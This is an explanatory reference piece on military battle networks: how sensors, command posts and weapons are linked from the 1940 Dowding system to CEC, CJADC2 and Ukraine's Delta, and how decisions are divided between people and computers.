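# Battle networks: how sensors, command and weapons are linked, and how control divides between people and computers

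## What a battle network is, and what its levels are

A battle network is the set of linked sensors, command posts, communications and weapons that a military force uses to find targets, decide what to do about them and act. Early battle networks included scouts, couriers, flags and telegraphs, according to Todd Harrison's *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a 2021 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Radar, sonar, radio and aerial reconnaissance gave the networks of the Second World War far more range and speed. Since then, sensors have begun to produce more data than people can read, and computers have taken over a growing share of the work between sighting a target and shooting at it.

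A kill chain is one pass through such a network, from finding a target to assessing the result of an attack on it. A sensor detects an object, and people or computers work out where it is, where it is heading and what it is. A person or program then decides whether to attack it and with what. If a weapon is launched, a sensor observes the target again to check the result. Harrison notes that people sometimes use "kill chain" for the network itself, but it helps to distinguish them. The network is the standing arrangement of people, machines and procedures. A busy network runs many kill chains at once, and they compete for the same radars, staff and missiles.

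### Britain's air defences in 1940

Royal Air Force Fighter Command's system during the Battle of Britain had all of these parts but no computer. Historians call it the Dowding system, after Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led the Command.

By the summer of 1940 Britain had 20 Chain Home radar stations and 30 Chain Home Low stations, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System*. Chain Home could detect aircraft 60 to 100 miles away, and Chain Home Low helped to find those flying below 1,000 feet. Over land, the Observer Corps followed raids by eye and ear. A bomber formation flying at 200 miles an hour would cover 60 to 100 miles in 18 to 30 minutes, and the rest of the system had to do its work in that time.

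The stations telephoned their readings to the Filter Room at Bentley Priory, Fighter Command's headquarters on the edge of London. Several stations might report the same raid at slightly different positions, or two raids might look like one. The filterers compared overlapping reports, corrected them and settled on a single position and course. According to Bentley Priory Museum, the room then passed the result to operations rooms at Command, Group and Sector level. Filtering took skill. RAFFCA, an association of British fighter controllers, records that scientists designed the process and that it worked well until the RAF took it over, when performance "deteriorated markedly". The RAF restored performance by recruiting people with a scientific or mathematical aptitude and making them officers, and the first 15 started in June 1940. The filterers produced tracks, and today a track is a computer's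 running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity.

Fighter Command had divided the country into Groups, and each Group into Sectors built around a main airfield. Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park's 11 Group covered London and the south-east. In its operations room, plotters used rakes to move markers across a large map. Each marker's colour matched a segment of the clock, so anyone could see how old the information was. The Group decided which squadrons to send up. A Sector controller steered them towards the raid by radio, and the leader in the air took charge once the pilots could see the enemy.

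In a despatch of August 1941, which The Gazette published five years later, Dowding explained how he had divided authority. He gave tactical control to the Groups, while Command headquarters normally set the methods. In intense fighting there was "no time for consultation", so Park "acted from day to day on his own initiative", and the two men talked when they could. This is delegation, in which a commander authorises a subordinate to decide within stated limits.

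Some of the limits were not well stated. Park regarded the squadrons of 12 Group, to his north, as reinforcements for him to call on. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded 12 Group, wanted them to fight over Park's area in their own right. The pre-war arrangements were vague about who had the right to decide, and good tracks and telephones could not settle that. Dowding, who had authority over both men, did not step in as the quarrel grew.

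### Three grids, four grids, five elements

Radar stations and the Filter Room form one natural group, operations rooms a second, and fighters and guns a third. Theorists have divided battle networks in other ways, and their terms overlap enough to cause confusion.

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka described a sensor grid, an engagement grid and an information grid in the 1998 article that introduced the US Navy's idea of network-centric warfare. Each grid is a network that performs one function within the larger battle network. Kamradt and MacDonald (1998), in *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, call the information grid a "back-plane" for computing and communications, meaning the common board that the sensors and weapons plug into. Sinex, Lilly and Harlow (2000) reproduce a slide showing the same layout from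 a briefing Cebrowski gave in June 1997, and remark that this early view left many questions open.

One of those questions is where command fits, since the third grid carries information and command has no grid of its own. Kamradt and MacDonald treat command and control as a process that the network links to sensors and weapons. *Network-Centric Warfare and the Operational Concepts of War*, a later student paper from the Naval War College (Sickert, 2000), assigns battle management to the engagement grid.

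In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Robert Work, US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, divides a battle network into four grids: a sensor grid, a C4I grid (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence), an effects grid, and a logistics and support grid. CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) shortens the second to C3I and renames the fourth "sustainment and regeneration". It also matches the grids to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe combat. The sensor grid covers observing, the C3I grid covers orienting and deciding, and the effects grid covers acting, while the sustainment grid supports the other three.

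Harrison's paper for CSIS divides a battle network into five elements, because it separates communications and processing from decision. The elements are functions, so one machine can perform several. An E-3 AWACS aircraft counts as both sensor and processing because it carries a radar and the computers and crew that analyse what the radar detects.

| Three grids used here | Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998 | Work, in CNAS | Harrison, in CSIS |
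|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor grid | Sensor grid | Sensor grid | Sensor element; processing that produces tracks |
| Command grid | No separate grid; the computing sits in the information grid | C3I grid | Decision element; processing that interprets tracks |
| Effects grid | Engagement grid | Effects grid | Effects element |
| Links between the grids | Information grid | Part of the C3I grid | Communications element |
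| Supply and repair | No separate grid | Sustainment and regeneration grid | No separate element |

This reference uses three grids: sensor, command and effects. The command grid consists of the people, computers and procedures that interpret information, decide and give orders. The effects grid consists of the weapons, jammers and cyber tools that act on an opponent, and the platforms that carry them. The main argument against the 1998 version is that it has no separate place for command, which is awkward for a reader who has to divide control between people and machines. This reference treats communications, including the data links that carry tracks between units, as connections between the grids. Supply has no grid here because, although it matters a great deal in a long campaign, it seldom raises the question of who may authorise an attack.

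The boundary between the sensor and command grids is the least clear of these. Under this scheme, the 1940 Filter Room belongs to the sensor grid and the operations rooms to the command grid. But a person or program in either grid that labels a track "hostile" has already made part of the decision to attack it.

### Tactical, operational and strategic

The same network also works at levels that differ in how long a decision may take, how much ground it covers and what kind of decision it is.

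The tactical level covers single engagements, fought over seconds to hours within reach of the sensors and weapons of one unit or a few units together. Decisions at this level include whether an object is hostile, which weapon can reach it and whether to fire now. The operational level covers the planning and direction of a campaign across a theatre, over hours to weeks. In Sickert's paper, this level links the tactical use of forces to strategic objectives. In CNAS's account, a staff makes sense of the whole battlespace, including friendly, allied and noncombatant forces, and builds a common picture of it. The commander forms an intent and chooses among candidate plans, called courses of action, and the staff turns the chosen one into orders. The strategic level covers whole countries over months and years. Political leaders and the most senior commanders decide whether to fight, for what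 ends and with what resources.

The air defence team on a warship has much less time to act than the staff of a theatre air operations centre. The team is a handful of people at consoles. If their radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives some 90 seconds later. In that time the team, with its computers, has to notice the missile, classify it, choose a weapon and fire, preferably with enough time left for a second shot. The operations centre has hundreds of staff and covers an area that may be thousands of kilometres across. Its main product is a daily order setting out what each squadron will attack, escort or refuel. Planning for each order starts two or three days ahead, so the staff have time to ask for another photograph or consult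 a lawyer.

The computers differ accordingly. Kamradt and MacDonald describe two American systems of the 1990s. The Global Command and Control System shared databases and displays among headquarters, and they call it essentially a planning net for the operational level. The Cooperative Engagement Capability fused the radar data of several ships and aircraft into one track accurate enough to fire on, so a ship could shoot at something its own radar had not detected. An error in a firing track must be caught within about a minute, while an error in a planning database may go unnoticed for a day without doing harm.

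Real organisations do not fit neatly into levels. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare's *Hugh Caswell Tremenheere Dowding* describes Dowding in 1940 as the strategist, Park as the operational commander and the Sector controllers as the tactical ones. In his own despatch, Dowding wrote that he gave the Groups "tactical control". The timescales mostly fit Dowding's wording. Park fought raid by raid, within hours. Dowding decided over weeks which squadrons to rest and which to move into the south-east, which is operational work by the definition above. Questions such as how many fighters to send to France went up to the War Cabinet. The US Army adopted the term "operational level" only in 1982, so any assignment of these levels to the commanders of 1940 is hindsight. It is still useful, because a computer that suits a problem lasting 90 seconds may be quite unsuitable for one lasting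 three days.

### How computers entered the network

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, used computers to do the arithmetic that the filterers had done by hand, and much of the Sector controller's as well. The US Air Force began operating it in 1958 to defend against Soviet bombers. Radars sent their returns over telephone lines to very large digital computers, which combined them into tracks and calculated courses for interceptors. Operators at screens pointed light guns at the tracks they wanted to examine, and they still identified aircraft and assigned weapons.

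In the 1980s Soviet planners worked on what they called the reconnaissance-strike complex, which was to link long-range sensors to long-range weapons across a theatre. Work told Eliason that the Soviets designed it as "a totally automated system" and meant to let the machine make the decisions. If that were right, it would be the earliest plan for a theatre-wide network without people in it. However, Work cites no Soviet document or historian, and he made the remark to contrast the Soviet plan with an American approach that he described as centred on people. His remark alone is not enough evidence to show what Soviet officers would have delegated.

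Automation was uneven in the Gulf War of 1991. American forces had guided weapons and new airborne and space sensors, and Harrison's paper for CSIS treats the opening air campaign as a classic case of using an advantage in air and space to produce effects on the ground. The command grid was much slower. Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, later said that target planners usually needed up to two days to get a photograph of a target, confirm its coordinates, plan the mission and get the plan to a bomber crew. Ground commanders tracked their own forces with maps, grease pencils and radio reports.

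Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed to close that gap. His introduction to Johnson and Libicki's collection *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, first printed in 1995, describes a "system of systems" made of sensors, C4I and precision force, which is close to the three grids used here. He expected it to produce a "near perfect" matching of missions to forces. Critics objected that the scheme fitted only the last war, which was fought in open desert against a passive enemy. Owens replied that forces in a city or a jungle may be harder to see, but that this was no reason to stop trying, and he asked what other approach would do better. His reply is a fair argument for buying sensors, but it does not show that the matching would be near perfect in a city such as Mogadishu.

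Network-centric warfare adopted Owens's idea and changed the division of labour in two ways. Cebrowski wanted "high speed automated assignment of resources to need", as Sickert quotes him, which would give computers some of the work of staff officers. He and his colleagues also wanted "self-synchronization", in which units that share one picture and know their commander's intent coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders. Alberts, Garstka and Stein developed the concept in their 1999 book *Network Centric Warfare*, which defines it as networking "sensors, decision makers, and shooters" to generate more combat power. They insist that organisation has to change along with the technology. They give the Battle of Britain as an example, attributing the advantage to radar together with the change in command structure that radar made possible.

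Sickert relays a simple model of why linking units should help. If each unit, or node, has a 5 per cent chance of holding a given piece of information, the chance that at least one of *n* nodes holds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40 per cent for ten nodes and 92 per cent for fifty. The model assumes that the nodes' chances are independent and that the information reaches whoever needs it. It also leaves out mistakes. If each node also has a 1 per cent chance of putting a false report on the network, the chance of at least one false report among fifty nodes is about 40 per cent, so a person or a program has to filter the reports.

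Some people inside the services doubted that any of this was a revolution. Kamradt and MacDonald judged the potential "probably overstated" and expected intelligence analysis to stay heavily dependent on people. They also pointed out that American naval officers already practised "command by negation", in which a subordinate goes ahead unless the superior says no. In *Network Centric Warfare*, published in a Royal Air Force journal, the Royal Navy officer Wise similarly saw an evolution of existing ways of fighting.

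The Third Offset Strategy, which Work promoted in the Pentagon from 2014, centred on artificial intelligence. Its premise was that China and Russia could now build theatre-wide networks nearly as good as the American ones, so the United States would have to gain an advantage by adding AI and autonomous systems to its own. In 1940 people had carried every message and made every choice, but Work described to Eliason a network in which machines exchange data with one another while a person "just watches the information flow" and steps in when a decision seems necessary.

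### In the loop and on the loop

A human can be "in" or "on" the loop, which is the cycle from observing to acting. With a human in the loop, an automated system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Command by negation works like the second arrangement, but between two people: a subordinate acts without waiting for approval while a commander watches and can stop them.

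Most decisions in battle networks have usually been made with a person in the loop, according to Harrison's paper for CSIS, and Harrison expects this to continue at some level for the use of lethal force. A person can be in the loop and still know little about the target. A fighter pilot can see roughly two miles, according to the paper, but will try to engage aircraft well beyond that. The radar detects an aircraft, a computer compares its signature with a database and labels it friend, foe or non-combatant, and the pilot can fire on that label alone. The pilot is in the loop because no weapon leaves the aircraft without the pilot's action. Whether the pilot's approval adds any check on the computer depends on what other information the pilot has and how readily the pilot doubts the display.

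The exception is a weapon that has to act faster than a person can approve. Harrison's example is the close-in gun that a warship uses as its last defence against missiles. Work would also consider leaving the decision to machines, mainly in defence against attacks that come too fast for people to react to. Harrison sees no need for a person to approve harmless actions, such as a computer redirecting a sensor or reallocating bandwidth under jamming.

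All of these arrangements can exist on one ship at the same time. The ship's computers may be re-pointing the radar without anyone's approval. Its close-in gun may be on automatic, with a sailor ready to order it to hold fire. A cruise missile in its launch cells may be waiting for a strike that an officer ashore has to approve. The three share sensors, screens and some people. They differ in how much time is available and how much harm a mistake would do, so the labels describe particular actions rather than a whole network.

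A person on the loop also needs enough time to use the veto. If the gun opens fire when a missile is two kilometres away and closing at 300 metres a second, the sailor has less than seven seconds to see that the target is wrong and stop the gun. In practice, most of the human control over that shot lies with whoever decided, perhaps hours before, to switch the gun to automatic.

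## How the sensor, command and effects grids are joined

In 1940, telephone lines joined the grids and carried mostly speech. A modern network sends several kinds of data over radio, cable and satellite. These data differ so much in size and urgency that a link that suits a headquarters can be useless for guiding a missile.

### What passes between the grids

The sensor grid produces measurements and tracks. A measurement is one radar reading of an object's range, bearing and usually elevation at one moment. A computer combines many measurements into a track. The command grid attaches an identity to the track, such as friendly or hostile, and sends orders to the effects grid. The effects grid reports back which launchers work, how many missiles are left and which targets its weapons are already engaging. After an attack, a sensor provides the data for a damage report.

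The needs below are rough, and they vary with the weapon and the target.

| Data | Capacity needed | Tolerable delay | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar measurements for guiding an interceptor | High, because every radar sends every reading | A second or two at most | Metres to tens of metres |
| Tracks for a shared picture | Low | Several seconds | Hundreds of metres may do |
| Identities | Very low | Seconds, and always before the decision to fire | The right label on the right track |
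| Orders and weapon status | Very low | Seconds against a missile, hours against a bridge | The right track number or coordinates |
| Damage reports | Low for text, high for video | Minutes to hours | Enough to show whether the target still works |

Part of the delay is travel time. According to Harrison's paper for CSIS, a signal takes about 0.25 seconds to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit and back to the ground, and more than 0.5 seconds if it is relayed between several such satellites. For satellites in low orbit, the trip takes about 0.01 seconds. A Mitchell Institute briefing (2021) gives similar figures of 0.239 seconds for geostationary orbit and 0.014 seconds for low orbit. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 75 metres in 0.25 seconds and 3 metres in 0.01 seconds.

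Waiting for a turn to transmit can add a much longer delay. If a link updates each track every 12 seconds, the same missile covers 3.6 kilometres between updates. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that a delay of one or two seconds may not matter for a short text message but rules out intercepting a missile. It argues that only lower orbits can reduce satellite delay, which is true of the signal's travel time. But one or two seconds is several times longer than a single trip through geostationary orbit, so queues, relays and processing must account for much of the rest of the delay.

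A receiver can partly correct for a known delay by predicting where the target has gone. This works while the target flies straight. If it turns at 2 g, it will be about 40 metres from the predicted position after 2 seconds, and nearly 2 kilometres away after 14.

### Finished tracks or radar measurements

Link 16, NATO's main tactical data link, mostly shares finished tracks. It divides time into 128 slots a second, and each participant transmits in its own slots and listens in the others. The standard version carries at most 1,536 words a second, each 75 bits long, or about 115 kilobits a second shared by all participants, according to Sorroche (2005) in *Tactical Digital Information Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)*. The slots repeat in a 12-second frame (ADBR, *Tactical Data Link 16*), and a participant nominally reports its own position once per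 frame.

To save capacity, the units on the link agree on which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit reports it. The message needs about six numbers for position and velocity, plus a coarse grade for accuracy. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, calculated how much accuracy is lost by limiting reports. If a radar takes a reading every 2 seconds but the link can update the track only every 12, the receiver may have to predict up to 14 seconds ahead. The region that has a 99 per cent chance of containing the target grows about threefold for a radar accurate to 1,200 feet and fivefold for one accurate to 30 feet. Lost messages have a similar effect, and Bath wanted a loss rate between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

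The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares radar measurements rather than finished tracks. Each ship's computer receives every unit's readings and runs the same calculation on them, so all the ships produce the same track. Pooling the readings helps most when the target manoeuvres. A tracking program assumes roughly straight flight between readings, so its estimate lags behind a turning target by an amount that grows with the square of the interval between them. Two identical radars that pool their readings halve that interval and cut the lag to a quarter. If each radar makes its own track and a computer averages the two, random errors shrink but most of the lag remains.

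Measurements are also short messages. Each takes six numbers (three coordinates and three figures for their accuracy), while a track with a full description of its own errors takes 33. Measurements load the network because there are so many of them. If 1,000 objects are in the air and each message is 300 bits, one radar reporting them all every 2 seconds needs 150 kilobits a second, which is more than a whole standard Link 16 net can carry. Ten radars need 1.5 megabits a second. Finished tracks of the same objects, each sent once every 12 seconds, need only 25 kilobits a second.

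Bath led the group that developed CEC's sensor-netting algorithms, so he had a stake in the answer, but his argument rests on ordinary tracking mathematics and he states its limits. Pooling measurements adds little accuracy for an object coasting above the atmosphere, because it cannot manoeuvre. Pooling can also make tracking worse if the radars are misaligned by more than the track's uncertainty. In that case it is safer to let each radar build its own track first.

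### Why only some shared data can guide a weapon

An interceptor's small seeker searches only a small patch of sky, so the network has to guide the interceptor close to the target. A track good enough to show an officer that something is approaching from the east may be much too imprecise to do this.

Radars measure range far better than angle. Bath says a modern radar can easily measure range to within 20 feet, but no antenna that fits on a ship or aircraft can match this in angle. At 50 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree puts the target 87 metres off to the side. A second radar viewing the target from another direction can measure precisely along the line where the first is imprecise, and combining their measurements can shrink the uncertainty by a factor of ten or more. The computer can do this only if it has the exact size and direction of each radar's errors, and Link 16's coarse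 accuracy grade omits most of that information.

Smoothing causes another problem because programs need different amounts of it. A program that schedules the launch of a long-range interceptor needs a heavily smoothed track, while one that matches the next radar reading to the right object needs a responsive one. Both can compute the track they need from raw measurements, but neither can recover detail that earlier smoothing has removed.

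Engineers have usually built a weapon and its radar as a matched pair. Bath and Miller (2012), in *Systems-of-Systems Network Engineering*, explain that this gives high performance but can make it impossible to fire the weapon on data from any other sensor. A shared message format does not solve the problem, because two systems can exchange data correctly and still fail to work together if they use slightly different models of the Earth's shape, or if one needs a more accurate track than the other supplies. Bath and Miller looked at three complex naval systems that did work, including the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), and found that each had needed about ten years of field experiments.

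### One cruise missile, two units

Suppose the sea-skimming cruise missile from the earlier example is flying at 300 metres a second towards a destroyer, whose own radar would detect it only about 90 seconds before impact. A radar aircraft at 7,500 metres has a horizon of more than 350 kilometres, so it can detect the missile much sooner, provided its radar can distinguish a small target from the reflections off the waves.

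Say the aircraft detects the missile 120 kilometres from the destroyer. Once its computer has a tentative track, the aircraft sends each new reading to the other units, through a relay if there is no direct path. The destroyer's computer converts the readings to its own coordinates, a step the Navy calls gridlock, and starts a track. The other ships' computers do the same, and all give the track the same number.

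The computers then look for an identity. They check whether the object has answered a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and they compare its speed and position with rules that an operator on one ship has entered for the whole group. This object has given no reply and is flying low and fast, away from any airway, so they label it an assumed enemy. (Such labels can be wrong, as the section on the sensor grid explains.)

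A person on the destroyer orders an engagement, or has already set the system to fire under certain conditions. The ship launches when the missile is 100 kilometres away. If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, the two meet 77 seconds later and 77 kilometres from the ship, with more than four minutes left for another attempt. During the interceptor's flight, the destroyer radios it course corrections calculated from the aircraft's readings. The interceptor's seeker guides it for the last few seconds. The older Standard Missile-2 homes on the reflection of a radar beam from a ship, so that ship needs a line of sight to the target. The newer SM-6 carries its own radar transmitter, so it can reach a target below the destroyer's horizon.

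Finally, the aircraft's radar shows whether the missile is still flying. The network has already shown every ship that the destroyer is engaging the missile, so a second ship doesn't need to fire an interceptor at it.

The Navy first fired at a target using another ship's data in June 1994, off Puerto Rico. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), written by the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, describes one Aegis cruiser shooting at a drone using a second cruiser's radar. That drone flew high and was fairly easy to hit. In harder trials that followed, with sea-skimming drones and heavy jamming, the missiles came within lethal distance "in almost all cases". The account gives no count of shots and misses, so the result is hard to judge.

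The laboratory expected the formal evaluation in 1998, but the Navy completed it in 2001. Grant (2002), in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control*, reports that a net of 11 units held 800 to 1,000 tracks over an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles during a four-hour stress test that year. The Navy's independent testers found the shipboard system effective and suitable without conditions. Grant, who managed the laboratory's part of the programme, calls this unusual for anything so large. According to a note added to the reprint of Bath's article, more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units had CEC by 2018.

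Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air extends the idea to targets beyond the horizon by adding more aircraft and the SM-6 missile. In September 2016, at White Sands in New Mexico, a Marine Corps F-35B detected a target drone and sent data on it through a ground station to a land-based copy of a ship's combat system. That system fired an SM-6, which hit the drone.

The US Army's version is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). Previously, a Patriot battery that lost its radar also lost the use of its launchers. IBCS connects radars and launchers of different types to common engagement centres, so a crew can fire a Patriot missile on a track that other radars supply. Trials in 2016 exposed unstable software, and the Army put off production. In August 2020, soldiers at White Sands used the system to destroy two low-flying cruise missile targets at nearly the same time, under jamming.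 In July 2021, a Patriot interceptor destroyed another cruise missile target using a track based on data from Army radars, a Marine Corps radar and F-35s. The Marine radar's data reached IBCS through CEC, so the test joined two services' fire-control networks.

These were a few shots on instrumented ranges at targets the crews expected. They prove that one unit can guide a weapon with another's data, but they are little evidence of how often this would work in a crowded battle.

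With CEC, an operator may also be approving a shot based on data from another ship or aircraft. The 1995 account says that firing on remote data is "essentially transparent" to operators and that the system needs no extra crew. A track from an aircraft 200 kilometres away looks much like one from the ship's own radar unless an officer calls up a display of the radars that contributed to it.

### Hubs, meshes and gateways

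Fighter Command's Filter Room was a hub. Every radar station reported to it, and it passed the information on to everyone else. A hub needs few links, only ten for ten units, and it gives every unit the same picture. But if the hub is lost, the exchange stops. In a mesh, units connect directly to one another and relay data for those out of reach. Ten units can have up to 45 links between them, so data can usually be routed around a broken one.

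Many links mix the two designs. The older Link 11 needs one station to control the net. Link 16 needs no controlling station while the net is running, but one unit must supply the reference time, and a central agency works out the time slots beforehand. CEC is closer to a true mesh. When a connection fails, every unit automatically calculates the same new schedule and sends data around the gap. This required narrow-beam antennas and atomic clocks, and the first ship sets weighed about 9,000 pounds each.

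Harrison argues that future networks should be meshes that can split into smaller networks and rejoin. But an infantry section cannot carry the equipment that a cruiser can. Watling (2023), in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, points out that fast, high-capacity radio uses too much power for most small units, and calls it a mistake to imagine one architecture for everything. He proposes a low-capacity mesh so that neighbouring units can keep track of each other, a fast, high-capacity network for directing fire, and a slower satellite-linked cloud for headquarters. The three would share data standards so that selected information could pass between them. His approach seems sounder because the needs differ so widely.

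Where standards differ, a gateway receives a message in one format, matches its fields to those of another and sends it on. The US Air Force needs gateways even between its own stealth fighters. According to Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), the F-22 uses a data link built only for F-22s, while stealth aircraft such as the F-35 use another. Both links are hard for an enemy to detect. Harrison describes U-2 aircraft carrying equipment that connects the two, and other aircraft that translate between Link 16 and radios on the ground. Northrop Grumman sells gateways, and its guide concentrates on what they make possible. Gateways also add a delay and can fail, and they cannot restore what the original message left out, so passing a Link 16 track through one does not turn it into fire-control data.

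Engineers cannot simply add every available source to a precise network. Grant wrote in 2002 that they still had to find ways of adding lower-quality data without corrupting the shared tracks, but he also cited modelling in which leaving radars out of the network made the joint picture less consistent. Simulators were also difficult to connect. In 2005 Sorroche counted five protocols for simulating Link 16, none of which worked with any other.

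### Joining headquarters: CJADC2

At the operational level, getting hundreds of systems to share any data is a bigger problem than saving milliseconds. The US air operations centre receives data from many of these systems. DSIAC's *Air Force Tasked with Developing New Battle Management Networks* (2016) quotes Robert Work asking for "ideas on how to connect sensing and effect grids" through one command grid, and for a wider air operations centre that would include other services and allies.

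Since 2019, the Pentagon's approach to joining these grids has been Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a concept meant to guide many programmes. In 2023 it added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2, to bring in allies. The early slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that people now largely regard this goal as unrealistic and unhelpful.

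GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that large operations centres still relied on "swivel chair" work, in which an analyst turns between several screens and types the data from them into another system. In October 2024 the Pentagon listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, such as tracking targets persistently and sharing data with allies. But it had no framework for deciding what to buy or for measuring progress, although it had requested more than $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal year 2025. Several of the commands that would fight with these systems could not explain how their own projects fitted into the wider effort.

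Some of the obstacles are legal or commercial. Officials classify data too restrictively to share them. Contractors own the interfaces to their software, so the government cannot freely connect other programs to it. Several officials also feared becoming dependent on a single supplier of AI software. The leaders of CJADC2 told GAO that solving such problems was outside their responsibility.

Experiments have gone better. US Central Command told GAO that tools from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours, though that figure doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. In another experiment, engineers joined a planning system to a logistics system so that planners could see at once whether supplies would support a plan, instead of comparing documents and slides by hand.

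CJADC2 was still unfinished in 2026. In April, The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) still presented it as a cornerstone of work with allies. The most concrete progress is in individual services. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control has four layers: applications, data, computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellites that move the data. The shared data layer matters most here because it lets artillery and supply programs draw on one record of a unit's location instead of each keeping its own.

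GAO's *Army Modernization* (August 2026) describes tests with two divisions. After an exercise in January and February, Army evaluators reported progress in all four layers and judged the communications resilient, though the exercise had not pushed them to full capacity. The evaluators postponed assessing how the data layer performs over poor connections until later events. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found no detailed schedule of which units would receive it when, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The Pentagon accepted both criticisms.

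### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's Delta system shows soldiers a map of friendly and enemy positions, which they open in a browser on a phone, tablet or laptop. Drone crews, satellites, fixed sensors and people on the ground supply reports, and many units connect through commercial Starlink terminals. Delta grew out of work by Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who built and flew drones, and the defence ministry later took over its development. In February 2023 the government formally approved Delta for military use and allowed it to run on cloud servers outside the country. In August 2025 the ministry announced that it had extended the system to all of the defence forces.

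Delta is a data hub because everyone reads from and writes to a common store, but users can reach it over whatever connection they have. A brigade headquarters and a small drone team can look at the same map. Delta's builders began with one shared picture and added functions such as live drone video and mission planning, whereas the Pentagon has spent years trying to connect existing systems.

Most public claims about Delta's results come from the Ukrainian government, which has an interest in praising it. Delta's map also cannot replace CEC, because an interceptor chasing a cruise missile needs far more precise and frequent readings than a map marker provides. A drone pilot needs only an approximate position, since the pilot can use the drone's camera to correct the aim at the end.

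### Decisions that move up and down

A shared picture lets a junior unit act without waiting for headquarters. A drone team that sees a new enemy position on Delta can attack it within minutes if its orders allow. A destroyer captain can use the network's data to fire at a missile that only an aircraft has detected.

The same picture lets a general watch the drone team. In 1940 Dowding could follow a raid on the map at Bentley Priory, but the Sector controllers had the radio contact with the pilots. Watling warns that new networks would let commanders see and direct even the smallest actions. Seeing them would help a commander decide where to send reserves, but it would be "disastrous" if operational commanders began interfering in tactical fights. His remedy is discipline, which is hard for a commander to maintain while watching live video of a battle going badly. Written limits on when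 a headquarters may intervene would be a firmer safeguard, though a plan can easily call for both central control and delegation. CJADC2's list of functions includes managing authorities such as the rules of engagement from above and leaving subordinates to carry out broad orders in their own way.

Some decisions move upward without a superior intervening. On a Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) net, an operator on the controlling ship can enter identification rules that every other ship's computer then applies, and can switch on rules by which the computers recommend which ship should engage which target. The captains of the other ships still give the order to fire, but the operator's rules have already determined what counts as hostile and which ship is recommended to shoot.

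## Deciding which decisions a computer may take

By the time a captain orders a launch, computers and other officers have already made several of the choices behind it. A commander dividing control between people and computers therefore has to assign each choice separately. Whether a whole weapon should be autonomous is too broad a question, because the same weapon may need a computer to follow hundreds of tracks and a person to decide what to do about one of them.

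### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people and machines share into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

Their model includes a ten-level scale, which fits the selection stage best. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, which puts the human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, which puts the human on the loop. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person.

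| Stage | Grid | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensor | An operator points the radar | A computer points the radar |
| Analysing it | Sensor grid as far as the track, command grid from the identity onwards | An operator judges whether an aircraft is hostile | A computer labels the track |
| Selecting a decision | Command | An officer chooses the target and the weapon | A computer chooses both, and an officer may veto |
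| Carrying it out | Effects | A crew aims and fires | A missile launches and steers itself |

CNAS's version of the grids combines orienting and deciding. The four-stage model separates them, so a commander can let a computer label tracks without letting it choose targets. The stages still affect one another. For example, a fighter pilot may keep the decision to fire but have only a computer's label to base it on.

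Parasuraman and colleagues judged a level of automation first by how it affected the operator's workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and skill. They then considered how reliable the automation was and how serious a wrong outcome would be. According to a NASA briefing, more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, though a system that shows operators what it is doing can reduce those problems.

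The model is less reliable for prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agree with critics that such models may not describe how operators behave there. It is safer to use the four stages as a checklist of what to decide, and to run trials to see how a crew copes with the result.

Once the decisions are listed, five tests help to set the level for each: how much time is available, how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it, how ambiguous the situation is, how good the data are, and whether a person could add anything in the time available.

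### How much time a person has

For a missile that skims the sea, the time available depends mostly on the curve of the earth. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth's radius as a third larger than it is, or about 8,500 kilometres. The radar horizon in kilometres is then about 4.12√h, with the height h in metres. A radar at height h₁ can see a target at height h₂ out to a distance of

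d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂).

For the earlier example of a ship's radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 28 kilometres. That is about 92 seconds' warning if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and about 32 seconds at 850.

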